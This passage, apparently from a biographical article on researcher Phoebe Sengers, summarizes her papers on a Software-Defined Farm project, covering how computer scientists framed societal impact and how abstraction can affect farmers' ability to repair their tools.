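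*Seam Work and Simulacra of Societal Impact in Networking Research*, a 2024 paper from the same project, examines how computer scientists described the good their system would do. They kept revising their account as they raised money, built the system, wrote it up and kept their partners on board. The paper calls these accounts "simulacra", likenesses that stand in for an effect on society, and finds that the researchers built their story of the system's success around them. The researchers cared about impact, but funding, publishing and the boundaries between disciplines still shaped what they could do about it. Urging computer scientists to care more about impact, as HCI researchers often do, therefore looks like a weak remedy.

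The grant behind both farm papers also supported *Analyzing abstraction in critical agri-food studies and computer science*, published in the journal *Agriculture and Human Values* in 2025. In computing, abstraction means hiding a system's details behind something simpler. The Software-Defined Farm relied on it so that a program could read a sensor whichever radio carried the data. The 2022 paper had already warned that hiding details can leave farmers unable to repair or adapt what they own.

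Sengers does not appear to have made any public statement on generative AI, AI safety or AI regulation.
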